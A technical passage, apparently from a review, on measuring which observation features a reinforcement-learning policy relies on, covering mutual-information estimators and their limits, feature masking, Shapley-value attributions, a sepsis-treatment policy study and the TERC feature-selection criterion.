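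The inequality holds for true averages, but MINE uses sample averages, for which it can fail. McAllester and Stratos (2018) explain why in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*. The second term averages an exponential, so a few rare pairs with high scores can dominate it, and a finite sample may contain none of them. In the extreme case, the network memorises the recording and gives every real pair a high score F and every shuffled pair a score of 0. The estimate is then F, which can be any number. McAllester and Stratos also found an error in the original proof that MINE needs only a moderate number of samples.

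MINE did poorly on small samples in *A robust estimator of mutual information for deep learning interpretability* (Piras, Peiris and colleagues, 2023), which compared estimators on 200 points drawn from distributions with known mutual information. MINE was slow and its estimates varied widely. The nearest-neighbour method was the fastest and mostly close to the true values, with some bias at moderate correlations. The paper's own estimator, which fits a mixture of normal distributions, agreed well with the true values and also gave an error bar.

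A low estimate is also weak evidence that little information is present if training has pushed the estimate down. Cetin and Celiktutan (2021), in *Domain-Robust Visual Imitation Learning with Mutual Information Constraints*, penalised an imitation-learning network for encoding whether an image showed the expert or the agent. They found that the network could still encode this information in ways that MINE did not detect, and changed the design of their models to prevent this.

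InfoNCE, which van den Oord and colleagues introduced in 2018, turns the problem into a multiple-choice test. For each feature value x, a network scores K actions, of which one comes from the same time step and the others come from other steps. The estimate is

$$\hat I = E\left[\ln\frac{e^{f(x_i,a_i)}}{\frac{1}{K}\sum_{j=1}^{K}e^{f(x_i,a_j)}}\right],$$

where f is the score. The real action's own score appears in the sum, so the fraction cannot exceed K and the estimate cannot exceed ln K. With 128 actions to choose from, the ceiling is 4.85 nats, or 7 bits. An agent with 15 discrete actions carries at most 3.9 bits, so the ceiling does not matter much there. For several continuous motor commands, an InfoNCE estimate near ln K may only reflect the size of the comparison.

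### The limit on guaranteed lower bounds

A better network cannot remove this kind of ceiling if the analyst wants a guaranteed lower bound. McAllester and Stratos consider any method that, for every possible distribution, returns a number below the true mutual information with 99% probability. They prove that with N ≥ 50 samples, this number is at most 2 ln N + 5 nats with at least 96% probability. For 4,096 samples, that limit is about 21.6 nats, or 31 bits.

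Their proof uses the Kullback-Leibler divergence, of which mutual information is a special case. Suppose p and q are two very different distributions, and a fraction 1/N of q is replaced with p. The divergence between p and this mixture is at most ln N. But N samples from the mixture have at least a one in four chance of including nothing from p, in which case they look exactly like samples from q. A method that must not overstate the divergence for the mixture therefore cannot report more than ln N for q, however large the true divergence is. *Wasserstein Dependency Measure for Representation Learning* (2019) restates the limit as a required sample size that grows exponentially with the mutual information. By that rule, confirming that the mutual information is at least 20 nats would take about 485 million samples.

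The limit applies only to guaranteed lower bounds that assume nothing about the distribution. McAllester and Stratos suggest giving up the guarantee and estimating mutual information as the difference between two entropies, each estimated with a predictive model. This suits a policy with random discrete actions, because the network already outputs the probability of each action. Averaging the entropy of those outputs over the recording gives H(A|S) for the whole observation, and averaging the probabilities gives the action distribution needed to compute H(A). Neither step requires binning the observation. For a single feature, the analyst still has to train a model that predicts the action from that feature alone.

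### Deterministic policies with continuous actions

Some quantities have no finite value to estimate. Suppose a policy computes a motor torque from its observation without any randomness, and the torque varies continuously. Knowing the observation fixes the torque to unlimited precision, so I(S;A) is infinite. McAllester and Stratos define the information between continuous variables as the largest value that any binning can give, and here finer bins always give more. If the torque is spread evenly between −1 and 1, the figures are:

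| Width of the torque bins | Number of bins | I(S;A) in bits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 20 | 4.32 |
| 0.01 | 200 | 7.64 |
| 0.001 | 2,000 | 10.97 |

Each halving of the width adds one bit, even though the policy is the same in every row. Adding noise instead makes the result depend on the chosen noise level. If the intended torque has a normal distribution with standard deviation 1, normal noise with standard deviation 0.1 gives 3.33 bits, and reducing the noise to 0.01 gives 6.64. This matters in practice because many algorithms train a policy with random actions and then deploy it with the randomness switched off, so the information jumps from finite to infinite even though the network has not changed.

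The nearest-neighbour method still returns a number, which can be misleading. If the action equals one feature, each point has k−1 closer neighbours in both x and a, and the formula gives ψ(N) − ψ(k), which depends only on k and the number of recorded steps, N. For 4,096 steps and k = 3, that is 10.7 bits, and doubling the recording adds another bit.

The mutual information between the action and a single feature can be finite even when the policy is deterministic. If the torque A is the sum of two independent continuous readings, X1 and X2, then X2 acts as noise when only X1 is known, so I(A;X1) is finite. Conditioning on the other reading removes that noise, so I(A;X1|X2) and I(A;X2|X1) are both infinite. Comparing features therefore requires one fixed bin width or noise level for the action, which the analyst should report with the result. A width that matches the motor's precision, or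 the smallest change in torque that affects the task, is easier to defend than a software default.

### Checks on an estimate

Estimators fail in different ways, so the most direct check is to test each one on data with a known answer. A fair binary feature that can be perfectly recovered from the actions should give 0.693 nats, which is its entropy, and a feature independent of the actions should give about 0.

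*Predictive Objectives Discard Exogenous Control-Relevant Features* (Pendharkar, 2026) compared encoders in two environments with small synthetic images. The images contained a patch whose brightness encoded a random bit, and the bit determined the best action. Pendharkar trained encoders with different objectives, then fitted an InfoNCE estimator on a held-out split of the data to measure how much each encoder's codes revealed about the bit. The estimate was 0.69 nats in both environments for encoders trained to reconstruct the image or to predict the bit from labels. In the simpler environment, it was 0.00 for encoders trained only to predict future codes, and a linear classifier recovered the bit from those codes only about half the time, no better than guessing.

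The results in the other environment were less clear. One objective gave 0.11 nats while the linear classifier reached only 52% accuracy, and another gave 0.16 nats with 61% accuracy. Pendharkar attributes the variation to random actions that happened to carry a little information about the bit in some runs. Estimator error could also contribute, and it is hard to tell the two apart with only three runs per objective. An estimate of 0.1 nats for a feature in a trained agent would deserve the same caution. Adding a coin-flip feature to the recording, like the random fifth feature in the cart-pole example, would show how large an estimate to expect when the actions reveal nothing about a feature.

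Held-out data matters most for neural estimators, because a network can memorise its training pairs. The analyst can train the scoring network on some episodes and compute the bound on others. Splitting by episode is safer than splitting by time step, since neighbouring steps are nearly identical.

Another check is to use several estimators. In *GDLAM*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) estimated how much a code learned from robot videos revealed about the robot's real actions. On held-out recordings, they applied the nearest-neighbour method, MINE, a linear model and the Barber-Agakov bound, which measures how well a trained model predicts one variable from the other. Their code did better than the competing codes on all four measures. Because the methods have different weaknesses, this agreement supports the ranking, but it does not establish the number of bits.

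### What actor and critic representations contain

The largest of these recent studies used the nearest-neighbour method on agents that play video games. Many reinforcement learning algorithms train an *actor*, which chooses actions, and a *critic*, which predicts future reward. Both first convert the observation O into a shorter code Z, called a *representation*, which they can share or learn separately. In *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, Garcin, McInroe and colleagues (2025) examined what each representation contains when the two are separate.

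They trained agents on Procgen, a set of 16 games with computer-generated levels, using 200 levels for training. After training, they sampled 4,096 time steps per measurement and applied the methods of Kraskov and colleagues and of Ross with k = 3. Other values of k and other distance measures gave broadly the same results. For PPO, a widely used training algorithm, separating the representations changed the estimates as follows, compared with a shared one:

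| Quantity | What a high value makes possible | Actor | Critic |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| I(Z;L) | Identifying the training level L | −20% | +35% |
| I(Z;V) | Predicting the future reward V | +37% | +41% |
| I((Z,Z′);A) | Recovering the action from two consecutive codes | +23% | −48% |
| I(Z;Z′) | Telling consecutive codes from unrelated ones | −96% | +324% |

The actor's code kept more information about actions and less about which level the agent was in, while the critic's code did the opposite. Garcin and colleagues also prove a bound on the gap between performance on training levels and on all levels. The bound grows with the square root of I(Z;L), the information the actor's code carries about the level, so a code with less of this information has a better guarantee on new levels.

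The 37% rise in the actor's information about future reward was unexpected, because nothing trained the separate actor to predict reward. Dividing I(Z;V) by I(O;V), the amount available in the observations, shows that the actor extracted nearly the same share with a shared representation (89%) as with a separate one (90%). The rise occurred because the observations had become more informative, apparently because the critic influenced which situations the agent visited. Without the division, it would have looked like a change in what the actor extracts.

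Some of these estimated ratios exceeded 1, even though a code cannot contain more information than the observation it comes from. This happened because the method sometimes underestimated the information in the high-dimensional images. Garcin and colleagues capped such values at 1. Many of their reported shares for action information are 100% with no variation, which the cap would produce even if the code had lost some of that information. The comparisons between codes are probably more reliable than those shares, because the codes are much smaller than the images.

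The action measure also differs from I(A;X) because it uses the codes before and after the action, so part of its information comes from the action's visible effect on the game. A high value shows that an observer could work out what the agent did, but not which observation features led the agent to do it.

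## Removing features: what a mask measures

Masking lets the analyst choose the inputs and watch how the policy's actions change, so, unlike an estimate from recorded behaviour, it can show which of its two matching sensors the balancing controller reads. But the result depends on what replaces the missing feature. For the same sensor, the measured effect can range from 0 bits to infinity across reasonable masks.

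### Ways to take a group away

Let G be the feature group to remove and R the remaining features. The simplest mask gives every feature in G a fixed value, such as zero. This shows what the policy would do if those sensors got stuck at that value. Cutting the group's input weights has the same effect as setting its features to zero, because the first layer multiplies each feature by its weights and adds up the products. Zero can be an ordinary, extreme or impossible reading, depending on how the inputs are scaled.

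Shuffling replaces G with its values from other, randomly chosen time steps. Each value is realistic but no longer fits the rest of the observation. Shuffling therefore shows how the actions respond to G as an input when G has no connection to R. The analyst should move all of G together, since shuffling its features separately would also break the relationships within G.

Another mask draws G from its distribution given R, so the complete observation stays realistic. It measures what G adds for an observer who already knows R. It is the hardest mask to build because it requires a model of that distribution.

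Retraining can mean two things. An analyst can train a new predictor to guess the recorded actions from R alone, which again shows what G adds for an observer who knows R. Or a designer can train a new agent without G, which shows whether an agent can learn the task without those features. Training a new agent is useful to someone who wants to leave out a sensor, but it reveals little about the existing agent. In *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, Beechey, Smith and Şimşek reject it as a way of explaining an agent for this reason. If the original policy was not optimal, the new one solves a different problem, and it may not converge at all when it cannot see its full state. They also reject fixed placeholder values, because an agent has no reason to treat a placeholder as "missing" unless it was trained to.

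### The cost of a mask in bits

One can compare masks by how well they predict the agent's actions. Let q(a|r) be any prediction of the action that does not use G. Its *log loss* at a time step is log₂(1/q) for the action the agent actually took, so a confident correct prediction costs little and a confident mistake costs a lot. Bringing in the true probability p(a|r) splits the expected log loss into two parts:

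$$E\left[\log_2\frac{1}{q(A|R)}\right] = E\left[\log_2\frac{1}{p(A|R)}\right] + E\left[\log_2\frac{p(A|R)}{q(A|R)}\right].$$

The first part is H(A|R). The second is the average over R of the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the true distribution to the prediction,

$$D_{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_a p(a)\,\log_2\frac{p(a)}{q(a)},$$

which is never negative. The policy's own probabilities, which use all the features X = (G, R), have an expected log loss of H(A|X). Subtracting this gives the cost of removing G. Since H(A|R) − H(A|X) is the conditional mutual information,

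$$E\left[\log_2\frac{1}{q(A|R)}\right] - H(A|X) = I(A;G|R) + E\big[D_{KL}\big(p(\cdot|R)\,\|\,q(\cdot|R)\big)\big].$$

For example, suppose an analyst removes the balancing controller's switch and predicts the command from the lean with 90% confidence, as if the motor always ran normally. The switch is set to "reversed" half the time, so the prediction is wrong half the time and its expected log loss is 1.737 bits. H(A|X) is 0, so the whole loss comes from removing the switch. The switch gives 1 bit of information to an observer who knows the lean, and the other 0.737 bits of loss come from the overconfident prediction.

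The loss from removing G is therefore an upper bound on I(A;G|R), whereas MINE and InfoNCE estimate lower bounds. A small loss is good evidence that G adds little information about A beyond what R provides, but a large loss may only mean that the prediction is poor. As with neural estimators, the analyst has to measure the loss on held-out episodes.

A mask also produces a prediction of this kind. If the mask draws replacement values g with probability m(g|r), averaging the policy's output over those values gives

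$$q(a|r) = \sum_g m(g|r)\,\pi(a|g,r).$$

When m is the true distribution of G given R, this average equals p(a|r), the divergence is zero and the result is exactly I(A;G|R). No other mask gives a smaller value. The averaging has to come before the logarithm. A deterministic policy gives probability 0 to every action but one, so scoring each replacement separately would produce an infinite loss if any of them changed the action.

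### A network wired to one sensor

Suppose the balancing controller is a network that computes its command from X1 and the switch X3, with no input from the second sensor, X2. Shuffling X1 gives the network a lean that is correct half the time. Averaged over many shuffles, it sends each command with probability 1/2, which has a log loss of 1 bit. The policy's own loss is 0, so removing X1 raises the loss by 1 bit, even though I(A;X1|X2,X3) is 0. In the identity above, the entire increase is divergence. An observer who knows X2 and X3 can predict the command perfectly, but the network can't produce it reliably without X1 because it doesn't receive X2.

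| How the analyst removes the feature | Cost of removing X1 | Cost of removing X2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Shuffling | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| Fixed value of 0, or cut input weights | infinite | 0 bits |
| Sampling from its distribution given the others | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| Training a new predictor of the actions | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| Training a new agent | no loss of reward | no loss of reward |

The result is infinite because, with X1 set to zero, the network is certain of the wrong command whenever the pole leans right. Real policies usually keep some randomness. If the network sent its intended command 99% of the time, the result would be 3.25 bits, over three times the entropy of the command. This result measures how confidently the network errs when the sensor reads zero, not an amount of information about the sensor.

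Shuffling shows which sensors a network reads. For a network that reads only X2, the result would be reversed, with a loss of 0 bits for X1 and 1 bit for X2. A third network might signal a lean to the right whenever either sensor reads 1. It would balance the pole equally well, and shuffling either sensor would cause a loss of 0.5 bits. No statistic of the recordings can distinguish the three networks, because they all produce the same table of observations and commands.

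Beechey, Smith and Şimşek nevertheless prefer to sample from the conditional distribution. Shuffling can combine values that correspond to no valid state, and they argue that a policy's response to such inputs has no clear interpretation. They grant that shuffling gives zero to features the policy never uses, but see little practical value in this because networks tend to use every input to some degree. Their objection is reasonable for the third network, because its training didn't determine what it should do when the sensors disagree, so the 0.5 bits reflect an accident of training. But an operator who wants to know what happens when X1 fails needs to know how the network responds to those inputs. For the first network, half the commands will be wrong when X1 fails, yet conditional sampling would measure no contribution from X1.

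### Shapley values with information as the payoff

Removing one group at a time still misses redundancy when the mask is conditional. Shapley values avoid this, because they also count the orders in which a feature comes before its copy. Covert, Lundberg and Lee applied them to whole data sets in *Understanding Global Feature Contributions With Additive Importance Measures* (2020). Their method, SAGE, takes as its payoff the improvement in a model's predictions when it knows a set of features S. If the loss is the log loss and the model is optimal, meaning that it outputs the true conditional probabilities, the payoff is the mutual information between the target and X_S. With the action as the target, the value of feature i among n features is then

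$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F\setminus\{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\; I(A;X_i|X_S),$$

where F is the set of all features. It is a weighted average of conditional mutual information over every set of features that the observer might already know.

*On Shapley Credit Allocation for Interpretability* (2020) points out that when a model isn't optimal, SAGE instead measures how much each feature improves that model's predictions over its average output. The optimality condition is hard to meet for a model of house prices or diseases, but a policy always meets it as a predictor of its own actions, because its outputs are by definition the probabilities of those actions given the observation.

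For the balancing controller, only the sets {X1, X3}, {X2, X3} and {X1, X2, X3} carry information about the command, and each carries 1 bit. The three features can be revealed in six orders. In four of them, at least one sensor comes before the switch, so revealing the switch adds the full bit. In the other two, the switch comes first and the next feature adds the bit, X1 in one order and X2 in the other. Averaging over the six orders gives Shapley values of 1/6 bit for each sensor and 2/3 bit for the switch, the same proportions as in the earlier example of a single command.

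With k matching sensors, the switch receives k/(k+1) of the bit and the sensors split the rest equally. With nine sensors, each receives about 0.011 bits, and an analyst might well dismiss all nine as noise.

The two sensors also receive equal credit when the network is wired only to X1. *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures* (2025) makes this criticism in general terms: Shapley values can give importance to features the model doesn't use, merely because they correlate with features that matter. Drawing the unknown features independently of the known ones, as shuffling does, removes that credit. The values for the network wired to X1 are then quite different:

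| Feature | Unknown features fit the known ones (bits) | Unknown features drawn independently (bits) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| X1 | 1/6 | 1/2 |
| X2 | 1/6 | 0 |
| X3 | 2/3 | 1/2 |

Both columns add up to 1 bit, so a reader cannot tell from the total which rule the analyst used. *iSAGE* (2023) describes this total, for the general method, as the expected improvement in loss over a prediction that uses no features. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) warns that concerns about assuming independent features in methods for single predictions also apply to SAGE. A report that gives "SAGE values" for a policy's sensors therefore needs to state how the software filled in the unknown features.

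Shapley values are also a poor guide to which features to keep. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* cites counterexamples by Fryer, Strümke and Nguyen, which show that the axioms behind Shapley values do not make them suitable for selecting features. In the controller example, dropping the two features with the lowest values leaves only the switch, which by itself carries 0 bits about the command, while keeping the switch and either sensor preserves all the information about the command. Choosing inputs calls for a criterion built for that purpose, such as the transfer entropy criterion of Westphal and colleagues.

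The players in a Shapley calculation can be agents instead of features. *Understanding Action Effects through Instrumental Empowerment in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Selmonaj, Štrupl and colleagues, 2025) treats the agents in a team as the players and calculates the payoff from the entropy of their policies. If one agent steps on a key that opens a path, and its teammate becomes more certain about where to go, the first agent receives credit. This measures influence between agents, but it doesn't identify which observation features the teammate responded to.

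### Behaviour with unknown features

SAGE describes a whole recording. To explain one decision, Beechey, Smith and Şimşek had to define what a policy would do in a particular state if it knew only some of the features. Their definition averages the policy's action probabilities over all the states that match the known features:

$$\mu(s_C,a) = E\big[\pi(S,a)\,\big|\,S_C=s_C\big],$$

where C is the set of known features, s_C their values, and the average weights each state by how often the agent visits it under its own policy. They prove that no other rule based on the same features has a smaller expected squared error against the original action probabilities. It is also the true probability of the action given those features, so by the log-loss identity no other rule has a smaller log loss either.

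They illustrate the definition with a vehicle that follows road signs. It turns right at a sign with a right arrow and a distance of 10 miles, and left at a sign with a left arrow and a distance of 2 miles. With no features known, each turn has probability 1/2. Either feature is enough to tell the signs apart, so direction and distance each receive 0.25 for the turn the vehicle makes. The credit would be the same if the vehicle used only the arrow.

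The paper separates this credit for behaviour from credit for *outcomes*, the return the agent can expect. It calculates outcome credit by letting the agent act on partial information in the state under study and on full information everywhere else. Both roads from the first junction lead to the destination and are equally long, so neither feature receives any credit for the outcome there. A feature can therefore determine which action an agent takes without affecting its expected return. At the second junction, a wrong turn takes the vehicle off the map. The expected return there is 9 with the sign and 4 without it, and the two features split the difference, receiving 2.5 each.

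Exact calculation soon becomes impossible because n features have 2ⁿ subsets, and each subset needs an average over all states. *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning* (Beechey and Şimşek, 2025) reduces the computation with two neural networks. The first receives a state with a random subset of features hidden and is trained to predict the policy's action probabilities for the full state. It can't recover them from partial information, so it learns their average, which is the μ above. The second network learns to output Shapley values for any state directly. It is trained on a least-squares problem whose solution is the Shapley values, and a final correction makes its outputs add up to the right total.

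The first network turned out to be unnecessary. Training can use the policy's action probability in one randomly chosen matching state instead of a predicted average over all matching states. Each sample is noisy, but the noise averages out during training. This change halved the total training time in a small version of the code-breaking game Mastermind, and the values were as accurate as those from a network trained with exact averages.

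That small game has 8 features and 53 states, so Beechey and Şimşek could check the approximations against exact values. The mean squared errors fell below 0.01. An error of 0.01 would still matter for some purposes, since it corresponds to a typical error of 0.1 in a probability. That is more than the 1/12 that each of the balancing controller's sensors received for a single command. In larger games, the number of training updates hardly grew between 24 and 36 features, although the number of subsets rises from about 17 million to 69 billion. This result shows that training converges, but the accuracy of the values is unknown because nobody can calculate the exact values for games of that size.

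### Choosing the groups

Grouping features changes the Shapley values as well as the masks. If the balancing controller's two sensors count as one player, the pair and the switch receive 1/2 bit each. If the sensors count separately, their values add up to only 1/3 bit. An analyst therefore has to form the groups before calculating Shapley values, rather than add up the members' values afterwards.

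The right way to group features often depends on the purpose of the measurement. A study of sensor failures would group all the features that come from one device, because they fail together. A test of whether a policy uses a kind of information, such as the position of an obstacle, should group every feature that reveals it. Leaving one copy of that information out of the group makes the result 0 bits under a conditional mask, and may hide the effect of any other mask if the policy can use that copy.

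Statistics can help find such features. In *Interaction-Breaking Adversarial Learning Framework for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Lee, Kang and colleagues (2026) wanted to stop some members of a team from observing the others during training, so that the team would learn to cope. They scored each observation feature by how much information its next value carries about the other agents' actions, given the observing agent's own action and the team's history. Their mask sets the highest-scoring features to zero. In one scenario of the strategy game StarCraft II, 35 features were known to encode the presence of an agent's seven teammates, and those 35 received the highest scores.

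Scoring features one at a time works only if the features do not depend heavily on each other. Lee and colleagues prove that the information in a group of features is at most the sum of their individual scores plus a term for interactions between them, and they found this term negligible in their experiments. In the balancing controller, each feature alone scores 0 bits, so the interaction term would have to account for the whole bit. When an environment has features whose meaning is known, checking the selection against them, as Lee and colleagues did, is a sensible precaution.

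### A sepsis treatment policy

Gross (2026), in *Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC*, used masks to examine a policy for ICU-Sepsis, a simulated treatment benchmark built from about 17,000 patient records. Sepsis is a runaway response to infection that can cause organ failure. The policy receives 47 features, such as blood pressure and laboratory results, and chooses one of 25 combinations of intravenous fluids and drugs that raise blood pressure. The benchmark has only 716 clinical states, so Gross could calculate the probability of survival exactly. It is 0.8751 under this policy, the highest any policy can achieve, and 0.633 under the worst possible policy.

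Gross first cut the input weights of one feature at a time and recalculated the survival probability. It fell most when he removed the feature for how much fluid the patient had received in the previous four hours. He then shuffled each feature's values across observations and measured how much the chosen treatments changed. Shuffling the same fluid feature changed them most in 93.4% of states. He concludes that the policy may have learned to continue or adjust the last dose instead of responding to the patient's condition. Such a policy could fail in a hospital where doses relate differently to patients' conditions, and this weakness can't be detected from its perfect benchmark score.

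Conditional mutual information would probably have missed the finding. Each clinical state is the centre of a cluster of patients in 47 dimensions, and the 46 features other than the previous dose very likely still distinguish the 716 states. If they do, they determine the treatment, and the previous dose adds 0 bits of information about it. This is the same situation as the network wired to one sensor, with the previous dose as X1 and the patient's condition as X2.

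The agreement between the two masks is weaker support than it looks, because both combine a patient's condition with a previous dose that may never occur with it in the benchmark. Part of the effect could therefore come from the network's unpredictable response to unfamiliar inputs. The results are good evidence that this network's output is highly sensitive to the previous dose, but weaker evidence that it ignores the patient's condition, since a policy can respond strongly to one input and still need the others. Gross also notes that the benchmark is a test for algorithms and should not guide medical practice.

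### Hiding fields from a language-model agent

When the observation is text, the analyst can delete a group outright. Chittepu, Addanki and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Compact State Abstractions for LLM Agents*, studied agents in which a language model chooses each action. Such agents usually receive a task's full history at every step. Chittepu and colleagues replaced the history with a short list of named fields, such as the current location or the places already searched, which a small program updates after each action. In two text-based environments, one with household tasks and one with science experiments, the agents succeeded about as often as they did with the full history.

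They then hid one group of fields at a time. The program continued to update all the fields, but the model received a copy without the group in question. This prevents errors from building up in the stored fields, so any change comes from what the model can't read. Hiding nothing reproduced the normal success rate, which confirms that the copying itself did no harm. The results cover the eight types of task for which the program kept structured fields, and each group appears in some or all of them:

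| Hidden group | Types of task | Change in success (percentage points) | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Progress and control | 7 | −36.1 | −42.3 to −29.7 |
| Recent observations | 4 | −29.3 | −36.6 to −22.1 |
| Places already searched | 5 | −29.1 | −35.6 to −22.7 |
| Objects and containers | 8 | −15.5 | −20.3 to −10.6 |
| Last action and its result | 5 | −10.0 | −17.1 to −2.9 |
| Inventory | 7 | −8.5 | −12.8 to −4.3 |
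| Current location | 8 | −5.2 | −9.7 to −0.8 |
| Goal | 8 | +0.5 | −3.3 to +4.1 |

Averages over several types of task can hide much larger effects on a single type. In one household task, the agent has to find an object, clean it and put it somewhere. Hiding the fields that record which objects are already clean cut the success rate from 0.73 to 0.04. The agent still found the object and picked it up, but kept cleaning it until it ran out of steps. It apparently treated the missing record as a sign that the object was still dirty, so even deleting a field can have the same effect as supplying a false value.

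Masking a group of features can understate their importance if a copy of the same information remains outside the group. For example, hiding the goal field made no measurable difference because the instructions in the model's prompt also state the goal. An agent needs to know its task, so masking both would almost certainly have had a large effect.

Chittepu and colleagues also counted how often the model's written reasoning or chosen action mentioned something in each field. In the household tasks, the goal accounted for 22.8% of these mentions, the most of any group, and progress and control for only 2.4%. Yet hiding progress and control had a larger effect than hiding the goal, so counting mentions is a poor substitute for removing the fields.

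These drops in success don't measure how much information a field supplies. A field that only settles a choice between two equally likely actions at one step in twenty supplies 0.05 bits per step, but an agent without it may never finish the task. Chittepu and colleagues prove that, for a task that either succeeds or fails, masking lowers the success rate by at most the sum, over all steps, of the average *total variation distance* between the original agent's action probabilities and the masked agent's. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to any set of actions. If it averages 0.01 at each of 40 steps, success can fall by up to 40 percentage points. The averages must be taken over the situations the masked agent reaches, so they can't be computed from recordings of the original agent alone.

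## The transfer entropy criterion for choosing features

A designer who wants to leave out useless inputs, such as the random fifth feature in the cart-pole example, needs a rule for deciding which features to keep. Westphal and colleagues look for the smallest set of features that says as much about the agent's actions as the full set does. If 𝒳 is the full set, they want the smallest subset S with

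$$H(A|S) = H(A|\mathcal{X}).$$

Several feature subsets can tie for smallest. For the balancing controller, {X1, X3} and {X2, X3} both leave no uncertainty about the command, and no smaller set does. The method first trains an agent on all the features and records its observations and actions. It then uses the recording to pick a smaller set of features and trains a new agent on that set.

### A drop in uncertainty

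The test for a single feature is the Transfer Entropy Redundancy Criterion, or TERC. The score of feature X_i is the uncertainty about the action without X_i, minus the uncertainty with every feature known:

$$\Phi_i = H(A|\mathcal{X}\setminus X_i) - H(A|\mathcal{X}).$$

A feature satisfies the criterion if its score is above zero. The right-hand side is the conditional mutual information I(A;X_i|𝒳∖X_i), so the quantity isn't new. For the balancing controller, the scores are 0, 0 and 1 bit, as in the first section.

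The name comes from *transfer entropy*, which Schreiber introduced in 2000 for pairs of time series. The transfer entropy from Y to X is

$$TE_{Y\to X} = I(X^t;Y^{t-1}\,|\,X^{t-1}),$$

the amount that the last value of Y adds for an observer who already knows the last value of X. This too is a conditional mutual information, but the observer knows different things. Schreiber's observer knows the target's past. The observer in TERC knows the other features at the same time step and none of the earlier actions.

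The difference matters for the cart that pushes left and right on an internal timer and never uses its accelerometer. If the accelerometer is the only observation feature, TERC assigns it the 0.531 bits calculated earlier. But the transfer entropy is 0, because the reading only reflects the previous push, and an observer who already knew that push would learn nothing from it.

A policy without memory is less troublesome. Once the whole observation is known, the previous action adds nothing, but it may partly make up for a missing feature. This gives

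$$I(A^t;X_i|\mathcal{X}\setminus X_i,A^{t-1}) = H(A^t|\mathcal{X}\setminus X_i,A^{t-1}) - H(A^t|\mathcal{X}) \le \Phi_i,$$

so the TERC score is at least as large as a version that also conditions on the previous action. Other work on control uses transfer entropy in the directional sense. In *Transfer-Entropy-Regularized Markov Decision Processes* (2017), the transfer entropy from the state to the control actions is a cost, and the best policy minimises the weighted sum of this cost and the ordinary one. That penalises information flow in general, whereas TERC looks for the features that supply it.

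### Why two copies both score zero

Each of the controller's matching sensors makes the other redundant, so a designer who keeps only the features with positive scores keeps just the switch and loses the whole bit. Westphal and colleagues call this selection rule the naive approach and prove that it loses information whenever two groups of features can replace each other in this way.

They build the idea on a quantity called *conditional redundancy*, which for two features they write as

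$$CR(A|X_1;X_2) = H(A|X_1) + H(A|X_2) - H(A|X_1,X_2).$$

Redundancy is perfect when all three entropies on the right are equal and lower than H(A). This is the minimum of the formula, not the maximum as the preprint says, because knowing both features can never leave more uncertainty than knowing one. The error doesn't affect the method, which uses only the equality and not the value of CR.

According to another theorem in the preprint, the naive approach does find the smallest set when no such pair of groups exists. As worded, the theorem fails when three or more features are copies of each other. Suppose the controller has a third matching sensor. Removing any two of the three loses no information, so no two single sensors count as a redundant pair. A sensor and a group of two don't count either, because the definition excludes groups with a superfluous member. Yet all three sensors score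 0, so the naive approach drops them all. The theorem needs the stronger condition that only one set of features carries all the information and has no superfluous member.

### Keeping one copy

The first of two algorithms handles redundancy by brute force:

1. Score each feature against all the others, and keep those with positive scores.
2. Try adding every possible group of the remaining features to the kept set, and note which groups lower the uncertainty about the action.
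3. Among groups that lower it by the same amount and add nothing to each other, keep the smallest.
4. Repeat with the features that are left.

Westphal and colleagues state as a theorem that this criterion gives the smallest sufficient set of features, however redundant the features are. But it requires checking every group of leftover features, and m features form 2ᵐ − 1 groups. That is about 4 million groups for 22 irrelevant features and about 141 trillion for 47.

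The second algorithm goes through the features once, in any order. It scores each feature against the others that remain, and if the score is 0, it drops the feature before going on. For the controller, X1 scores 0 and is dropped. X2 then has no remaining copy, so it scores 1 bit and stays, as does the switch. If the search starts with X2, it keeps X1 instead.

Scoring each feature once is enough. Dropping a feature with a score of 0 leaves H(A|S) unchanged, so the final set keeps all the information about the actions. A feature that was needed when it was scored remains needed, because dropping others cannot reduce the uncertainty about the actions when it is missing. Fifty features therefore take 50 scores, whereas a method that rescores every remaining feature after each removal could take 1,275.

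The guarantee of finding the *smallest* set requires that no two groups of different sizes provide the same information about the action. Suppose the controller has the lean, the switch and a third sensor that reports the correct command directly. A search that tests the lean first drops both the lean and the switch and keeps only the direct sensor, while a search that tests the direct sensor first drops it and keeps the other two. Both results carry the whole bit, but only the first is minimal.

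Small errors in the estimated scores can also add up. By the chain rule, the total information lost in the search is the sum of each dropped feature's true score at the time it was removed. Dropping twenty features that each supply 0.02 bits, too little to detect, would lose 0.4 bits in total.

The algorithm chooses inputs for a new agent, and its choice can misrepresent which inputs the old agent uses. If a network uses only the sensor X1 and the search happens to start there, the algorithm discards X1.

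### What one score leaves together

A positive score shows that a feature adds information, but not whether it does so alone or in combination, because the score is the sum of the feature's unique information and the synergy. Williams and Beer's *partial information decomposition* would separate these two quantities, which an analyst can't do with ordinary mutual information, even knowing its value for each feature and for the pair.

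Suppose a robot's command consists of a direction bit and a speed bit. In one robot, device X supplies the direction and device Z supplies the speed. In another, both devices supply the same direction bit, each also supplies a second bit, and the speed is the XOR of those two second bits. In both robots, the direction bit and the other bits the devices supply are fair and independent.

| Quantity (bits) | Separate devices | Overlapping devices |
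| --- | --- | --- |
| I(A;X) and I(A;Z) | 1 each | 1 each |
| I(A;X,Z) | 2 | 2 |
| TERC scores of X and Z | 1 each | 1 each |
| Unique information of X and Z | 1 each | 0 each |
| Redundancy | 0 | 1 |
| Synergy | 0 | 1 |

If X fails, the first robot has no source for its direction, while the second can still get it from Z. Only the last three rows distinguish the robots, and their values depend on how the analyst defines redundancy. Williams and Beer's original measure assigns one bit of redundancy and one bit of synergy to both robots, which is the fault Griffith and Koch objected to. The number of terms also grows quickly with the number of sources, from 18 for three sources to 7,579 for five.

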